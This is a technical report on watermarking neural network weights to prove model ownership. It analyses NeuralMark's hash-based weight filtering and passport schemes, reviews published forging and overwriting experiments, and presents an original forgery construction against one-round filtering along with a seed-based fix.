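$$w^{(r)} = \left[\, w_i^{(r-1)} \;:\; b_i^{(r)} = 1 \,\right], \qquad r = 1, \dots, R$$

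Here $b^{(r)}$ is the repeated watermark. The next round starts again with the same watermark on the shorter row.

Yao and colleagues illustrate this with 16 weights and four-bit watermarks. The owner's watermark is 1010 and the adversary's is 0110. Numbering the weights from 1 to 16 gives:

| | Owner (1010) | Adversary (0110) | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before filtering | 1 to 16 | 1 to 16 | All 16 |
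| After round 1 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9, 11, 13, 15 | 2, 3, 6, 7, 10, 11, 14, 15 | 3, 7, 11, 15 |
| After round 2 | 1, 5, 9, 13 | 3, 6, 11, 14 | None |

The second round matches the watermark's bits to the remaining weights in order, regardless of their original numbers. From the adversary's eight weights, the pattern 0110 0110 keeps the second, third, sixth and seventh, which are weights 3, 6, 11 and 14. The two selections share no weights partly because of the choice of example, since two unrelated selections of four weights from 16 share one on average.

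A hashed watermark has about as many ones as zeros, so each round keeps about half of the remaining weights. Yao and colleagues used four rounds for image models, which leaves about one weight in 16, and ten for GPT-2, which leaves about one in 1,024. More precisely, if $h$ of the watermark's $n$ bits are ones, $R$ rounds keep a share of about $(h/n)^R$. In a 256-bit watermark, $h$ is typically between 120 and 136, so four rounds keep between 4.8% and 8.0% of the weights.

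The positions depend only on the watermark and the length of the row, so they stay the same throughout training. An attacker who knows the algorithm and the layer still can't compute the positions without the watermark. However, the key, the watermark and the positions are no longer separate secrets, because anyone who learns the key can work out the other two.

### Embedding and verification

The owner next divides the filtered weights into $k$ groups and averages each one, a step called average pooling. The result, $\tilde{w}$, takes the place of the averaged weights in the Uchida scheme:

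$$\tilde{w} = \mathrm{AVG}\big(w^{(R)}\big), \qquad \tilde{b} = \sigma(\tilde{w}K)$$

The largest layers of ResNet-18 have 2,359,296 weights each. Four rounds would leave about 147,000 of one such layer's weights. If the owner pools these into 256 averages, each average covers 576 weights.

The training loss is the same as in the Uchida scheme, with the hashed watermark as the target. Yao and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, a hundred times the value Uchida and colleagues used. The watermark loss acts only on the weights that pass the filter, while the task loss trains the whole network.

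When the owner finds a suspect model, they give the verifier the key, the watermark, the layer and the number of rounds. The verifier filters and pools the suspect's weights, extracts the bits with $K$, and accepts the claim only if both of these conditions hold:

- The detection rate $\rho$ reaches the threshold, which is 88.29% for 256 bits.
- The watermark is the hash of the key, $H(K) = b$.

The second condition blocks the forgeries that worked against the Uchida scheme. If a forger negates one column of $K$ to correct one bit, the new key hashes to an unrelated watermark, and the filter selects different weights to read the bits from. Gradient descent fails for the same reason, because a small step in $K$ doesn't bring the claimed watermark closer to the extracted one. Yao and colleagues calculate that a made-up key would pass with a probability below $2^{-128}$, assuming that the hash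 behaves like a random function.

The hash condition wouldn't be enough if claimants could submit their own list of carrier weights. The identity-matrix forgery would still work, because the forger could hash the matrix first and then list weights whose signs match the digest. In NeuralMark, the same digest fixes the list, so the forger can't pick weights to match it. A claimant can still choose the layer and the number of rounds, which remain outside the hash, but this allows far fewer options than a free list of positions would.

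### What pooling adds

Pooling is meant to protect the watermark against fine-tuning and pruning. The watermark loss pushes every weight in a group in the same direction, so the pushes add up in the average. There is no reason to expect this from later training on another task. If that training changes the weights in a group of $s$ by independent random amounts, the average typically moves only $1/\sqrt{s}$ as much as a single weight, or 1/24 as much for a group of 576. Pruning a random 40% of the weights shrinks each average to roughly 60% of its value. Shrinking all the averages by the same factor doesn't change the sign of any sum, so the bits don't change.

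Yao and colleagues tested this by removing the pooling step from NeuralMark. They used a ResNet-18 that they had trained on CIFAR-100, and either fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 at three learning rates (the size of each training step) or set a share of the weights in the watermarked layer to zero:

| Attack | Detection rate with pooling | Detection rate without | Model accuracy with pooling | Model accuracy without |
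|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 93.74% | 93.26% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.005 | 100% | 100% | 92.25% | 92.20% |
| Fine-tuning, learning rate 0.01 | 96.87% | 81.64% | 91.25% | 90.68% |
| Pruning 40% | 100% | 90.62% | 69.86% | 71.82% |
| Pruning 60% | 99.21% | 78.51% | 43.88% | 57.50% |
| Pruning 80% | 99.21% | 69.92% | 9.85% | 16.14% |

The most important result is from fine-tuning at a learning rate of 0.01. Without pooling, only 209 of the 256 bits survived, fewer than the 227 needed for verification, and the thief's network still had about 91% accuracy. With pooling, 248 bits survived.

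The pruning results matter less than the gap in detection rates suggests. With 40% of the weights pruned, both versions pass the threshold. At 60% and 80%, only the version with pooling passes, but the network has already lost much of its accuracy, which was about 76% before the attack. Pruning also reduced accuracy more in the model with pooling, by almost 14 points at 60%. The paper doesn't explain this difference, which could be due to variation between training runs.

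Each additional round of filtering leaves fewer weights to pool into each average. In the ResNet-18 example, going from four rounds to eight would cut each average from 576 weights to 36. Yao and colleagues found that resistance to pruning declined slightly with six and eight rounds, which they attributed to the smaller groups.

### Cost in accuracy and training time

Yao and colleagues embedded NeuralMark in 13 kinds of network, and the detection rate was 100% in every one before any attack. For AlexNet and ResNet-18, they compared accuracy with and without the watermark on five image datasets. Accuracy was sometimes higher with the watermark and sometimes lower, but never by more than 0.4 percentage points. They tested nine more image networks on CIFAR-100 alone. The largest losses were 1.26 points for WideResNet-50 and 1.22 for VGG-13, while MobileNet-V3-L gained 0.69. They report a single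 accuracy for each case, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be noise.

Some of these networks performed poorly even without a watermark. ViT-B/16, an image model built on the transformer design that language models use, reached only 39.07%, probably because the team trained it from scratch on a small dataset. It scored almost the same with the watermark (39.22%), but this is weak evidence of how much a watermark would affect the performance of a well-trained transformer.

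The choice of layer and the length of the watermark also had little effect on accuracy. On CIFAR-100, ResNet-18's accuracy was 76.23% without a watermark. It was between 76.30% and 76.73% when Yao and colleagues marked one of four randomly chosen layers, and 75.86% when they marked all layers. With watermarks of 64 to 2,048 bits, accuracy was between 75.84% and 76.51%, and every bit was extracted correctly.

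With six or eight filtering rounds, accuracy again stayed within about one percentage point of the unmarked network. The paper's comparison with four rounds seems to contain a copying error. It lists accuracies of 94.79% on CIFAR-10 and 76.74% on CIFAR-100, but in the main results, those figures are for VoteMark, and NeuralMark's are 94.50% and 76.34%.

The extra training time is small. Yao and colleagues measured the time for one pass through CIFAR-100 with ResNet-18:

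| Method | Seconds per pass | Extra time |
|---|---|---|
| No watermark | 23.60 | |
| VanillaMark | 24.34 | 3% |
| NeuralMark, 1 round | 24.49 | 4% |
| NeuralMark, 4 rounds | 25.19 | 7% |
| VoteMark | 35.17 | 49% |
| GreedyMark | 47.43 | 101% |

GreedyMark is slow because it sorts the weights to select the important ones, and VoteMark is slow because it computes the watermark loss several times. Such timings depend heavily on the implementation. De Sousa Trias and colleagues timed the Uchida scheme on ResNet-18 with CIFAR-10 and found that it increased the time per pass from 12 to 49 seconds. In the same test, WaterMAS took 19 seconds and a later version of HufuNet took more than four minutes.

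The largest model in the NeuralMark experiments is GPT-2 Medium, a 2019 language model with about 355 million weights. Yao and colleagues adapted it and the smaller GPT-2 Small to E2E, a dataset for generating short restaurant descriptions. They used LoRA, which freezes the original weights and trains small added matrices. The small model's score on BLEU, which measures how closely the output matches reference texts, went from 69.36 to 69.59, and the medium model's went from 68.70 to 67.73.

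By comparison, Brown and colleagues assume 1.8 trillion weights for a model like GPT-4, about 5,000 times as many. A larger model has more room for 256 bits, so the loss of accuracy may well stay small. But five passes over a set of restaurant descriptions are very different from the long training of a modern language model, so the experiments don't show how NeuralMark would affect such training.

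## Does the hash stop forging?

NeuralMark's hash condition is a strong defence against a forger who adjusts a key step by step, because every change to the key also changes the watermark that the key must produce. A key that matches 140 of the 256 bits is therefore no better a starting point than a new key.

This argument doesn't cover an attacker who looks for a key that works with almost any digest, and a simplified version of NeuralMark has such keys.

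### Passports with a hashed signature

Passport schemes used a hash against forging before NeuralMark did. In Fan and colleagues' original design, the owner's passport generates scale factors that the network needs, and the signs of those factors carry a signature that the owner chooses freely. *Trapdoor Normalization with Irreversible Ownership Verification* (Liu, Weng and colleagues, 2023) showed that an attacker who obtains the real passport can make a second one that works just as well. The attacker could be a former employee or anyone who saw the passport when the owner used it in a public dispute.

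Their attack freezes the network, adds noise to the real passport, and trains the noise for 200 passes. The noise has to preserve the model's accuracy and the signature while making the passport as different from the original as possible. On ResNet-18, the forged passports reproduced the signature perfectly on all four image datasets, both for Fan and colleagues' design and for Zhang and colleagues' later version. Accuracy never fell by more than 1.3 points. The forged passports differed greatly from the real ones, with cosine similarity falling from 1 at the start of training to as low as −0.53.

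Trapdoor Normalization closes this route by computing the signature from the passport:

$$b = 2H(P_\gamma) - 1$$

The formula turns each 0 of the digest into −1 and keeps each 1. The verifier checks the model's accuracy with the passport in place, reads the signs, and compares them with the hash of the passport. A forged passport can still produce the owner's signs, but its hash will be different.

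For Trapdoor Normalization, Liu and colleagues calculated that a forged passport would match 90% of a 320-bit signature with a probability of at most 4 × 10⁻⁵¹, but they did not run their attack against it. The calculation requires 320 independent bits, whereas MD5, the hash function in their experiments, produces only 128. If the owner stretched a single digest over the whole signature, the probability of a perfect match by chance would be about 3 × 10⁻³⁹, which is much larger but still too small to matter.

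Xu, Cui and Chang (2025), in *CHIP*, did run the attack, on several passport schemes including their own. Their attacker has the real passport and 30% of the training data. These are the results for AlexNet on CIFAR-100:

| Scheme | Accuracy with the genuine passport | Accuracy with the forged passport | Signature bits matched | Hash bits matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan and colleagues | 64.04% | 65.27% | 100% | No hash |
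| Zhang and colleagues | 68.09% | 67.49% | 100% | No hash |
| Trapdoor Normalization | 67.57% | 67.01% | 100% | 46.96% |
| CHIP | 68.78% | 48.24% | 100% | 52.69% |

The forged passports gave the right signature in every scheme, and only the comparison with the passport's hash exposed them. Results on the other datasets were similar.

CHIP also makes the scale factors depend more directly on the passport, so a forged passport reduces accuracy by 13.68 points on average. This second defence is less reliable because the drop is sometimes small. On Caltech-101, a set of photographs in about 100 categories, AlexNet's accuracy fell only from 71.69% to 64.21%, which a lenient verifier might accept.

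The hash matches are near 50%, the level expected by chance, because the attack optimises the accuracy and the signature but ignores the hash. Xu and colleagues also tested attacks that aimed for altered signatures, with anything from none to all of the bits flipped, and the hash match stayed near 50%. These tests confirm that the check catches the known attack, but they don't include an attacker who tries to satisfy the check.

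An attacker can still present a stolen passport even if a hash stops them from making a different one. CHIP partly addresses this with a chameleon hash, a hash function with a secret key that lets its holder find other inputs with the same output. CHIP computes the signature by hashing the passport together with a number that encodes a copyright text. The owner can then give each customer a different passport and number that produce the same signature, but only the owner's number decodes to readable text. A thief who presents a customer's passport therefore has no readable text to show, and presenting the owner's passport produces a text that names the owner.

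The experiments assume the thief has only one customer's passport. Two customers who pooled their passports would have two inputs with the same hash, and in the simplest chameleon hashes, one such pair is enough to calculate the secret key. CHIP's security against colluding customers therefore depends on which chameleon hash the owner uses.

### The odds of a lucky key

NeuralMark applies the same idea to the key matrix, with $b = H(K)$. If an attacker can't steer the hash, they can still try keys and hope that one passes. Proposition 1 in Yao and colleagues' paper limits the chance of this. It assumes that the hash function's outputs are uniformly distributed, and that the attacker presents a key $K'$ different from the owner's, together with its correct hash. If the verifier requires at least $q$ matching bits, this pair passes with a probability of at most

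$$2^{-n}\sum_{j=q}^{n}\binom{n}{j}$$

The proof assumes that each bit of the attacker's watermark independently has a one-half chance of matching the bit extracted from the model. There are $2^n$ equally likely patterns of matches and mismatches, and the sum counts those with at least $q$ matches. With four bits, one of the 16 patterns passes if the verifier allows no mismatches, and five pass if it allows one.

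For 256 bits, the bound is about $2^{-129}$ if 227 must match and about $2^{-126}$ if 226 are enough. This probably explains why the threshold differs slightly between the two versions of the paper. The preprint set it at 88.28% and gave the probability as less than $2^{-128}$. But 226 matches out of 256 (88.281%) meet that threshold, so the bound was about four times too high for the claim. The AAAI version raises the threshold to 88.29%, which requires 227 matches and makes the claim correct.

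The bound applies to a single attempt, but a forger can try as many keys as their hardware allows. A forger who tested a trillion keys per second for a century would make about $2^{72}$ attempts and succeed with probability about $2^{-57}$. Trying each key on every layer and with several different numbers of filtering rounds might multiply the attempts by a few hundred, which makes little difference.

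The probability per attempt needs to be this low. *On the Possibility of Non-invertible Watermarking Schemes* (Li and Chang, 2004) describes how researchers in the 1990s tried to prevent forgery of image watermarks by deriving the watermark from a hash of the original image. Others then found attacks on several of these schemes. One problem was the false alarm rate, the chance that a detector finds a watermark that nobody embedded. If that rate is around $2^{-10}$, a forger needs only about a thousand attempts, however good the hash function is.

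### Forging tests on NeuralMark

Yao and colleagues tested forging on ResNet-18 models marked with each of four schemes. The figures are the detection rates of the forged watermarks:

| Dataset | VanillaMark | VoteMark | GreedyMark | NeuralMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100% | 100% | 50.70% | 48.56% |
| CIFAR-100 | 100% | 100% | 52.85% | 49.41% |

Yao and colleagues tested VanillaMark (the Uchida scheme) and VoteMark against a forger who solved for a key, but tested NeuralMark and GreedyMark against only ten random forgeries. They justify this by arguing that NeuralMark's hash makes solving for a key infeasible.

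The test therefore assumes the claim about NeuralMark that most needs testing. Random guesses match about half the bits in any scheme, including the Uchida scheme if the forger doesn't solve for a key. Ten failures are also too few to estimate the odds of success well. A forger with a one-in-four chance of success would still fail all ten attempts about one time in 18. The case for NeuralMark's resistance to forging depends almost entirely on the mathematical argument.

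### Why a private list of weights is not enough

Yao and colleagues use the identity-matrix forgery to argue that the hash must determine which weights carry the watermark. If claimants could submit a private list of weights, a forger could see the digest first and then pick weights with the right signs. The forger would need only 256, from a layer that may have more than two million.

The example shows that claimants must not be free to choose the weights. A public rule that always uses the same weights, regardless of the digest, would also defeat the identity-matrix forgery, since the forger would have to accept whatever signs those weights have. NeuralMark makes the selection depend on the digest to hide the carrier weights from an attacker who wants to overwrite them. That dependence weakens the proof against forging.

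### A gap in the proof

The proof of Proposition 1 treats the digest and the extracted bits as unrelated. This would be correct for a Uchida scheme with $b = H(K)$ and fixed carrier weights, because the key and the weights would determine the extracted bits and the hash would supply an independent target. It is also correct for Trapdoor Normalization, where the signs depend on the passport and the model, not on the hash.

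In NeuralMark, however, the digest $b$ also selects which weights the verifier extracts the bits from. A forger can try to build a key that detects which weights the filter selected and returns the digest that selected them. The analysis below is original to this report.

Take a layer of 16 weights, a four-bit watermark and one filtering round. Suppose that the weights, in groups of four, are the rows of an identity matrix:

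(1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0), (0, 0, 0, 1)

The filter applies the same four-bit pattern to each group, and pooling averages whatever remains of the group. The forger presents this key:

$$K = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & 1.5 & -0.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & 1.5 & -0.5\\ -0.5 & -0.5 & -0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}$$

The forger can't control what $K$ hashes to, but it hardly matters. Here is the extraction for two possible digests:

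| | If the digest is 1010 | If the digest is 0110 |
|---|---|---|
| Weights kept in each group | First and third | Second and third |
| Pooled averages | (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0) | (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| Sums after multiplying by $K$ | (0.5, −0.5, 0.5, −0.5) | (−0.5, 0.5, 0.5, −0.5) |
| Extracted watermark | 1010 | 0110 |

In both cases, the pooled averages are half the digest, and the key turns them back into the digest. The same happens for all six digests with two ones. The key also works for the eight digests with one or three ones, and fails only for 0000 and 1111. A random digest therefore passes with probability 14/16, whereas the limit in Proposition 1 is 1/16.

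If the forger is unlucky and gets 0000 or 1111, they can double every entry of $K$. This doubles the sums without changing their signs, so the key works as before but has a new hash. The forger can keep rescaling the key until its hash is suitable.

The identity pattern makes the arithmetic easy, but the forgery doesn't depend on it. In a larger layer, the filter repeats the $n$-bit digest along the row in blocks of $n$ weights. Suppose that each pooling group covers a whole number of these blocks. Let $M$ be the matrix whose entry in row $g$ and column $i$ is the average of the weights at position $i$ in the blocks of group $g$. If the digest has $h$ ones, the pooled weights are

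$$\tilde{w} = \frac{1}{h}\,(Mb)^\top$$

The forger knows the weights and can therefore compute $M$. They then solve the linear equations

$$M^\top K = nI - J$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and $J$ is a matrix of ones. With this key, the sum for every bit that should be 1 is $n/h - 1$, which is positive unless all the bits are ones. The sum for every bit that should be 0 is −1. The key in the small example is half of this solution.

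The forgery works under these conditions:

- There are at least as many pooled values as watermark bits.
- The pooling groups start and end at block boundaries.
- The columns of $M$ are linearly independent (full rank), so that the equations have a solution.
- If the pooling window has a fixed length, the digest also needs the right number of ones, for example exactly half. About one 256-bit digest in 20 has exactly 128 ones, so the forger would need to rescale the key about 20 times.

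Realistic models can meet these conditions. The largest layers of ResNet-18, for example, divide exactly into 9,216 blocks of 256 weights. If the owner pools the filtered weights into 256 equal groups, each group covers 36 whole blocks, regardless of the digest. $M$ is then a 256 × 256 matrix of averages of trained weights, which very probably has full rank. A laptop can solve equations of this size in well under a second. With one filtering round, such a layer would be open to forging despite the bound of $2^{-129}$.

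This doesn't break NeuralMark with its default of four rounds. The second round applies the digest to the weights that the first round kept, so whether the second round keeps a weight depends on several bits of the digest and on how many ones come before that weight's position. The pooled weights are no longer proportional to $Mb$, so the equations above don't apply.

The verification procedure takes the number of rounds as an input. If the claimant can supply this number, a forger could submit a one-round key for a model that its owner marked with four rounds. Verifiers should therefore fix the number of rounds in advance.

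Even with four rounds, the extracted bits depend on the digest, and nobody has published a test of whether a forger can exploit this. A forger could try to generate many random digests, compute the pooled weights that each one selects, and train a key to predict the digest from those weights. The training does not have to pass through the hash function, so the avalanche effect would not prevent it.

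The key wouldn't have to be very accurate. If it matched 60% of the bits on average and the matches were independent, the chance of reaching 227 would rise from $2^{-129}$ to about $2^{-78}$, which is still too small for forging to be practical. At 80%, the chance would be about one in 6,000, and a forger could quickly make that many attempts by rescaling the key. How accurate such a key could be is an open question. The answer probably depends on the number of pooled values, since each one gives the key more information about the digest.

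### Generating the key from a seed

The gap exists because the claimant can design the key. Honest owners draw $K$ at random, but the verifier has no way to check this. The repair is to make claimants submit a short secret seed $s$ instead of a matrix, and to compute everything else from it:

$$K = G(s), \qquad b = H(s)$$

Here $G$ hashes the seed and expands the result into as many random-looking numbers as the matrix needs. The owner adds a different label to the seed for each function, so that the two outputs are unrelated. The verifier accepts only the seed and recomputes $K$ and $b$. The filter works as before, and training doesn't change.

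A forger can now choose only the seed, and each seed gives an unpredictable matrix. Whichever weights $b$ selects, a random column of $K$ is equally likely to give a positive or a negative sum, because the same column with all its signs flipped is just as likely. Each bit therefore matches with probability one half, independently of the others. The proof of Proposition 1 assumes this, so the bound now holds for any number of rounds, provided the hash functions behave like random ones. The owner also no longer has to store a large matrix exactly, although the generator must produce identical numbers on every machine.

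Li and Chang used a similar idea for images. Their watermark is a sequence of $n$ values, each $1$ or $-1$, which a cryptographic generator produces from a seed of only $m$ bits. At most $2^m$ of the $2^n$ possible sequences are valid watermarks, so a random image is very unlikely to contain any of them.

They proved that a forger who can often find a valid watermark and its seed in a marked image could be used to break the generator. To test whether a sequence came from the generator or from truly random coin tosses, someone could embed it in an image and hand the image to the forger. The forger would often succeed if the sequence came from the generator, but would fail if it was truly random, because the image would almost certainly contain no valid watermark. This test would tell the generator's output from true randomness, which a secure generator rules out.

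The proof requires the watermark to be long enough for its seed. Kang, Shi and Huang, in *Achieving non-ambiguity of quantization based watermarking*, calculated that Li and Chang's example needs a watermark of more than 3.07 billion elements, far more than an ordinary image can hold. *Non-ambiguity of blind watermarking* gives a general rule, under which the length should be about

$$n \ge 1.39\,\frac{m}{a^2}$$

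where $a$ is the detection threshold divided by $n$. Li and Chang embed the watermark very faintly and set $a$ to 1/200, with a seed of $\sqrt{n}$ bits. Putting these values into the rule gives a length of about three billion, in line with Kang and colleagues' figure.

NeuralMark's threshold is much stricter. With 227 matches and 29 mismatches, $a$ is (227 − 29)/256, or about 0.77, and the rule allows a seed of up to 110 bits for a 256-bit watermark. A 100-bit seed gives $2^{100}$ possible keys, each with a probability of about $2^{-129}$ of passing on an unrelated model. For a given layer and number of rounds, the chance that any of them passes is about one in 500 million, so even a forger with unlimited computing power would probably have no passing key to find. A much shorter seed would reduce this chance further, but it would also make it easier for an attacker to find the owner's seed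 by trying every possibility.

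## How does overwriting erase a watermark, and does secret selection prevent it?

Forging leaves the weights alone. In overwriting, the attacker retrains them, and can damage the owner's watermark without knowing the owner's key. They draw a key $K_a$ and a watermark $b_a$ of their own and train the stolen model further on the same kind of loss that the owner used:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_m + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_e(\tilde{b}, b_a)$$

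Neither loss protects the owner's bits. The attacker chooses $\lambda$, which multiplies the gradient of the watermark loss, and the learning rate $\eta$, which multiplies the weight changes from both losses.

NeuralMark hides which weights carry the owner's watermark, so that an attacker's watermark mostly lands on other weights. This works well against an attacker who also changes only a small selection of weights, but gives much less protection against one who changes the whole layer. The published tests only partly cover whole-layer attacks.

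### Two watermarks in the same weights

In the Uchida scheme, both parties' keys act on the same averaged weights $w$. Leaving aside the task loss, one training step changes them by

$$\Delta w = \eta\lambda \sum_j (b_{a,j} - \tilde{b}_{a,j})\,K_{a,j}^\top$$

This shifts the owner's sum for bit $i$ by $\Delta w K_i$, which may be positive or negative.

Take the three-weight layer from the earlier examples, in which the owner's key gives "11". An attacker draws the columns (0.5, 1, −1) and (−1, 0.5, 0.2), which currently give "00", and wants them to give "11". The watermark loss pushes the weights along 0.61 times the first column plus 0.59 times the second. With a learning rate of 0.1, one step has these effects:

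| | Weights | Owner's sums | Owner's bits | Attacker's sums | Attacker's bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | (0.43, −0.09, 0.56) | 0.80, 0.25 | 11 | −0.43, −0.36 | 00 |
| One step, $\lambda$ = 1 | (0.40, 0.00, 0.51) | 0.65, 0.31 | 11 | −0.31, −0.30 | 00 |
| One step, $\lambda$ = 10 | (0.14, 0.81, 0.07) | −0.64, 0.81 | 01 | 0.81, 0.28 | 11 |

The stronger step installs the attacker's watermark and flips the owner's first bit. Both parties wanted the same string, so the conflict comes from their keys. The owner's second bit is now harder to flip, because the attacker's change happened to push it in the right direction. An attacker who doesn't know the owner's key can't choose which bits to flip, so even a very strong attack leaves about half of the owner's bits correct.

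In a realistic layer, the owner's key columns are random and unrelated to the attacker's changes. If those changes add up to a vector of length $d$, each of the owner's sums shifts by a random amount with standard deviation $d$. A bit flips when the shift has the opposite sign to the sum and is larger in magnitude. About 2% of the bits flip when the sums have size $2d$, 16% when they have size $d$, and 31% when they have size $d/2$.

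A layer can often hold both watermarks. Two 256-bit watermarks impose 512 conditions on the signs of the sums, and 576 averaged weights can almost always satisfy all of them. The first watermark disappears because the attacker does not train the weights to preserve it.

### Early measurements

Nagai and colleagues tested this in 2018. They embedded a 256-bit watermark with the Uchida scheme in each of three layers of different sizes, then trained in a second watermark with a different key. These are the owner's detection rates afterwards:

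| Length of the second watermark | 576 averaged weights | 1,152 averaged weights | 2,304 averaged weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 bits | 69.1% | 91.4% | 99.6% |
| 512 bits | 59.0% | 76.2% | 93.4% |
| 1,024 bits | 48.9% | 57.1% | 80.1% |
| 2,048 bits | 47.3% | 49.3% | 64.5% |

In the smallest layer, a second watermark no longer than the first defeated the owner's claim under the 88.29% threshold that Yao and colleagues later used. The attack barely reduced accuracy. In the two larger layers, test error stayed between 7.35% and 7.96%, about the same as without an attack.

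The damage depends mainly on how many bits the attacker writes for each averaged weight. To give $n_a$ random sums a size of $t$, the attacker has to change $M$ averaged weights by a vector of length at least

$$d \approx t\sqrt{\frac{n_a}{M-n_a}}$$

For 256 bits, this is 0.89$t$ in the smallest layer and 0.35$t$ in the largest. If the owner's sums also have size $t$, the expected share of wrong bits is 13%, 3% and 0.2% in the three layers. The measured shares were 31%, 8.6% and 0.4%, so the formula predicts the trend but underestimates the damage. One likely reason is that training doesn't take the shortest route to the new watermark. Another is weight decay, a standard training rule that steadily shrinks all weights. This also shrinks the owner's sums, and nothing in the attacker's training restores them.

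*Performance Comparison of Contemporary DNN Watermarking Techniques* (Chen, Rouhani and colleagues, 2018) compared the Uchida scheme with DeepSigns, which reads its bits from the network's internal responses. The Uchida scheme's bit error rate rose from 0.309 to 0.41, 0.511 and 0.527 as the attacker's watermark grew, while the rate for DeepSigns stayed at zero.

This evidence is weaker than it appears. The four error rates for the Uchida scheme are identical to those that Nagai and colleagues found in their smallest layer, so Chen and colleagues probably reused them. Chen and colleagues also give the length of the attacker's watermark as one to four times the number of weights, but in the original experiment it was 0.44 to 3.6 times. The comparison also comes from the developers of DeepSigns, who had already claimed better resistance to overwriting in *DeepSigns* (2018). *DICTION* (2022),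 which proposes a rival scheme, accepts that DeepSigns resists overwriting, but only for short watermarks.

An attacker also has to find the marked layer. Li and colleagues' survey describes an attack that finds it by measuring the spread of the weights. A sum $wK_j$ can only be large if the weights are large enough, so embedding tends to increase their variance. The standard deviation grows roughly in line with the watermark's length, which lets the attacker detect the watermark, estimate its length and overwrite it. By 2021, they judged most schemes "very weak against fine tuning and overwriting attacks".

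### How much two selections overlap

Yao and colleagues assume that the attacker already knows the layer. Each filtering round keeps about half of the remaining weights, so if the owner's and the attacker's filters are independent, the attacker's filter selects any one of the owner's carrier weights with a probability of about

$$\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^R$$

after $R$ rounds. For one of ResNet-18's largest layers, with 2,359,296 weights pooled into 256 averages, the expected numbers are:

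| Filtering rounds | Owner's carrier weights | Share the attacker also selects | Weights per average | Shared weights per average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2,359,296 | 100% | 9,216 | 9,216 |
| 1 | 1,179,648 | 50% | 4,608 | 2,304 |
| 2 | 589,824 | 25% | 2,304 | 576 |
| 4 | 147,456 | 6.25% | 576 | 36 |
| 6 | 36,864 | 1.6% | 144 | 2.25 |
| 8 | 9,216 | 0.4% | 36 | 0.14 |

Individual pairs of filters vary around these values. After one round, with 256-bit watermarks, the overlap is typically between 45% and 55%.

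Yao and colleagues generated five counterfeit watermarks and compared their selections with the owner's. They plotted the overlap for up to five rounds and found that it fell "towards zero", which fits the expected 3% after five, though they don't give percentages in the text. The test confirms the arithmetic but provides no evidence about training, since the selections depend only on the watermarks and the length of the row.

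A small overlap weakens the attack. Suppose the attacker's training moves each of their carrier weights in one part of the layer by the same amount. With four rounds, only 36 of the 576 weights in the owner's average for that part move too, so the average and the owner's sums shift one-sixteenth as much as they would if all 576 moved. An attack that would otherwise flip 31% of the bits would flip practically none.

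A secret random list of weights would overlap with the attacker's selection as rarely as a hash-selected list would, and Yao and colleagues accept that a private filter without a hash also resists overwriting.

### Overwriting tests on NeuralMark

Yao and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 with the owner's watermark. The attacker then retrained it for CIFAR-10 over 100 passes through the data while embedding a second watermark in the marked layer. This reflects a realistic theft, in which the thief adapts the model to a different task. In the first series of tests, they varied $\lambda$. The figures are the owner's detection rates:

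| $\lambda$ | NeuralMark | Uchida scheme | GreedyMark | VoteMark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 48.82% | 100% |
| 10 | 100% | 100% | 51.17% | 100% |
| 50 | 100% | 100% | 55.07% | 100% |
| 100 | 100% | 94.53% | 54.29% | 96.48% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 53.90% | 49.60% | 59.37% |

The attacker's own watermark had a detection rate of 100%, and the accuracy of the retrained models stayed between 92.77% and 93.65%. An attacker can therefore raise $\lambda$ greatly without harming the model. Of the four schemes, only NeuralMark withstood the strongest setting. It also kept every watermark bit at every value of $\lambda$ when the team swapped the two datasets.

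The Uchida scheme did better than its reputation suggests. It lost no bits up to $\lambda$ = 50 and was still above the threshold at $\lambda$ = 100. VoteMark behaved similarly, which makes sense because it uses the same carrier weights.

Yao and colleagues describe the attacker's embedding at $\lambda$ = 1,000 as a thousand times stronger than the owner's, which is true of the push at the start of training but not of the finished watermark. Once a bit has the right value, the push on it fades roughly as $e^{-t}$, where $t$ is the size of its sum. Against a constant opposing push, multiplying $\lambda$ by 1,000 therefore raises the final size of the sum by only about $\ln 1{,}000$, or 7.

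In the second series, they varied the learning rate:

| Learning rate | NeuralMark | Uchida scheme | GreedyMark | VoteMark | Accuracy of the NeuralMark model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 100% | 100% | 48.82% | 100% | 93.65% |
| 0.005 | 99.60% | 73.04% | 50.00% | 78.90% | 91.76% |
| 0.01 | 92.18% | 62.10% | 49.60% | 60.15% | 91.58% |
| 0.1 | 50.78% | 47.26% | 53.12% | 54.29% | 75.2% |
| 1 | 44.53% | 53.51% | 48.04% | 53.51% | 10.00% |

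At a learning rate of 0.01, NeuralMark kept 236 of its 256 bits, nine more than it needed, while the other schemes failed. At 0.1, the attack removed NeuralMark's watermark but also much of the model's accuracy, so Yao and colleagues count the attack as ineffective. The results were similar with the datasets reversed. The detection rate was 96.48% at 0.01 and fell to 60.54% at 0.1, where accuracy was only 51.88%.

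The results for $\lambda$ = 1 and for a learning rate of 0.001 are identical for all four schemes, so the team evidently varied $\lambda$ at a learning rate of 0.001 and varied the learning rate at $\lambda$ = 1. They report no test that combines a large $\lambda$ with a higher learning rate, although an attacker could raise both.

### The attacker's choice of embedding

The strength of the evidence from these tests depends on which weights the attacker's watermark changed. Yao and colleagues report the attacker's loss and the layer, but not whether the attacker used a hashed filter.

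The attacker almost certainly used each scheme's own embedding method, judging by the results for GreedyMark. This scheme extracts a single string from the weights without a key, so if an attacker uses its procedure to embed a new string perfectly, the owner's string can match only about half of the new one by chance. GreedyMark's detection rate was close to 50% in every test, even with the weakest settings, which did not affect the Uchida scheme. Against NeuralMark, the attacker would therefore have used a new key, a new hashed watermark and a new filter, and embedded the watermark in about one-sixteenth of the layer.

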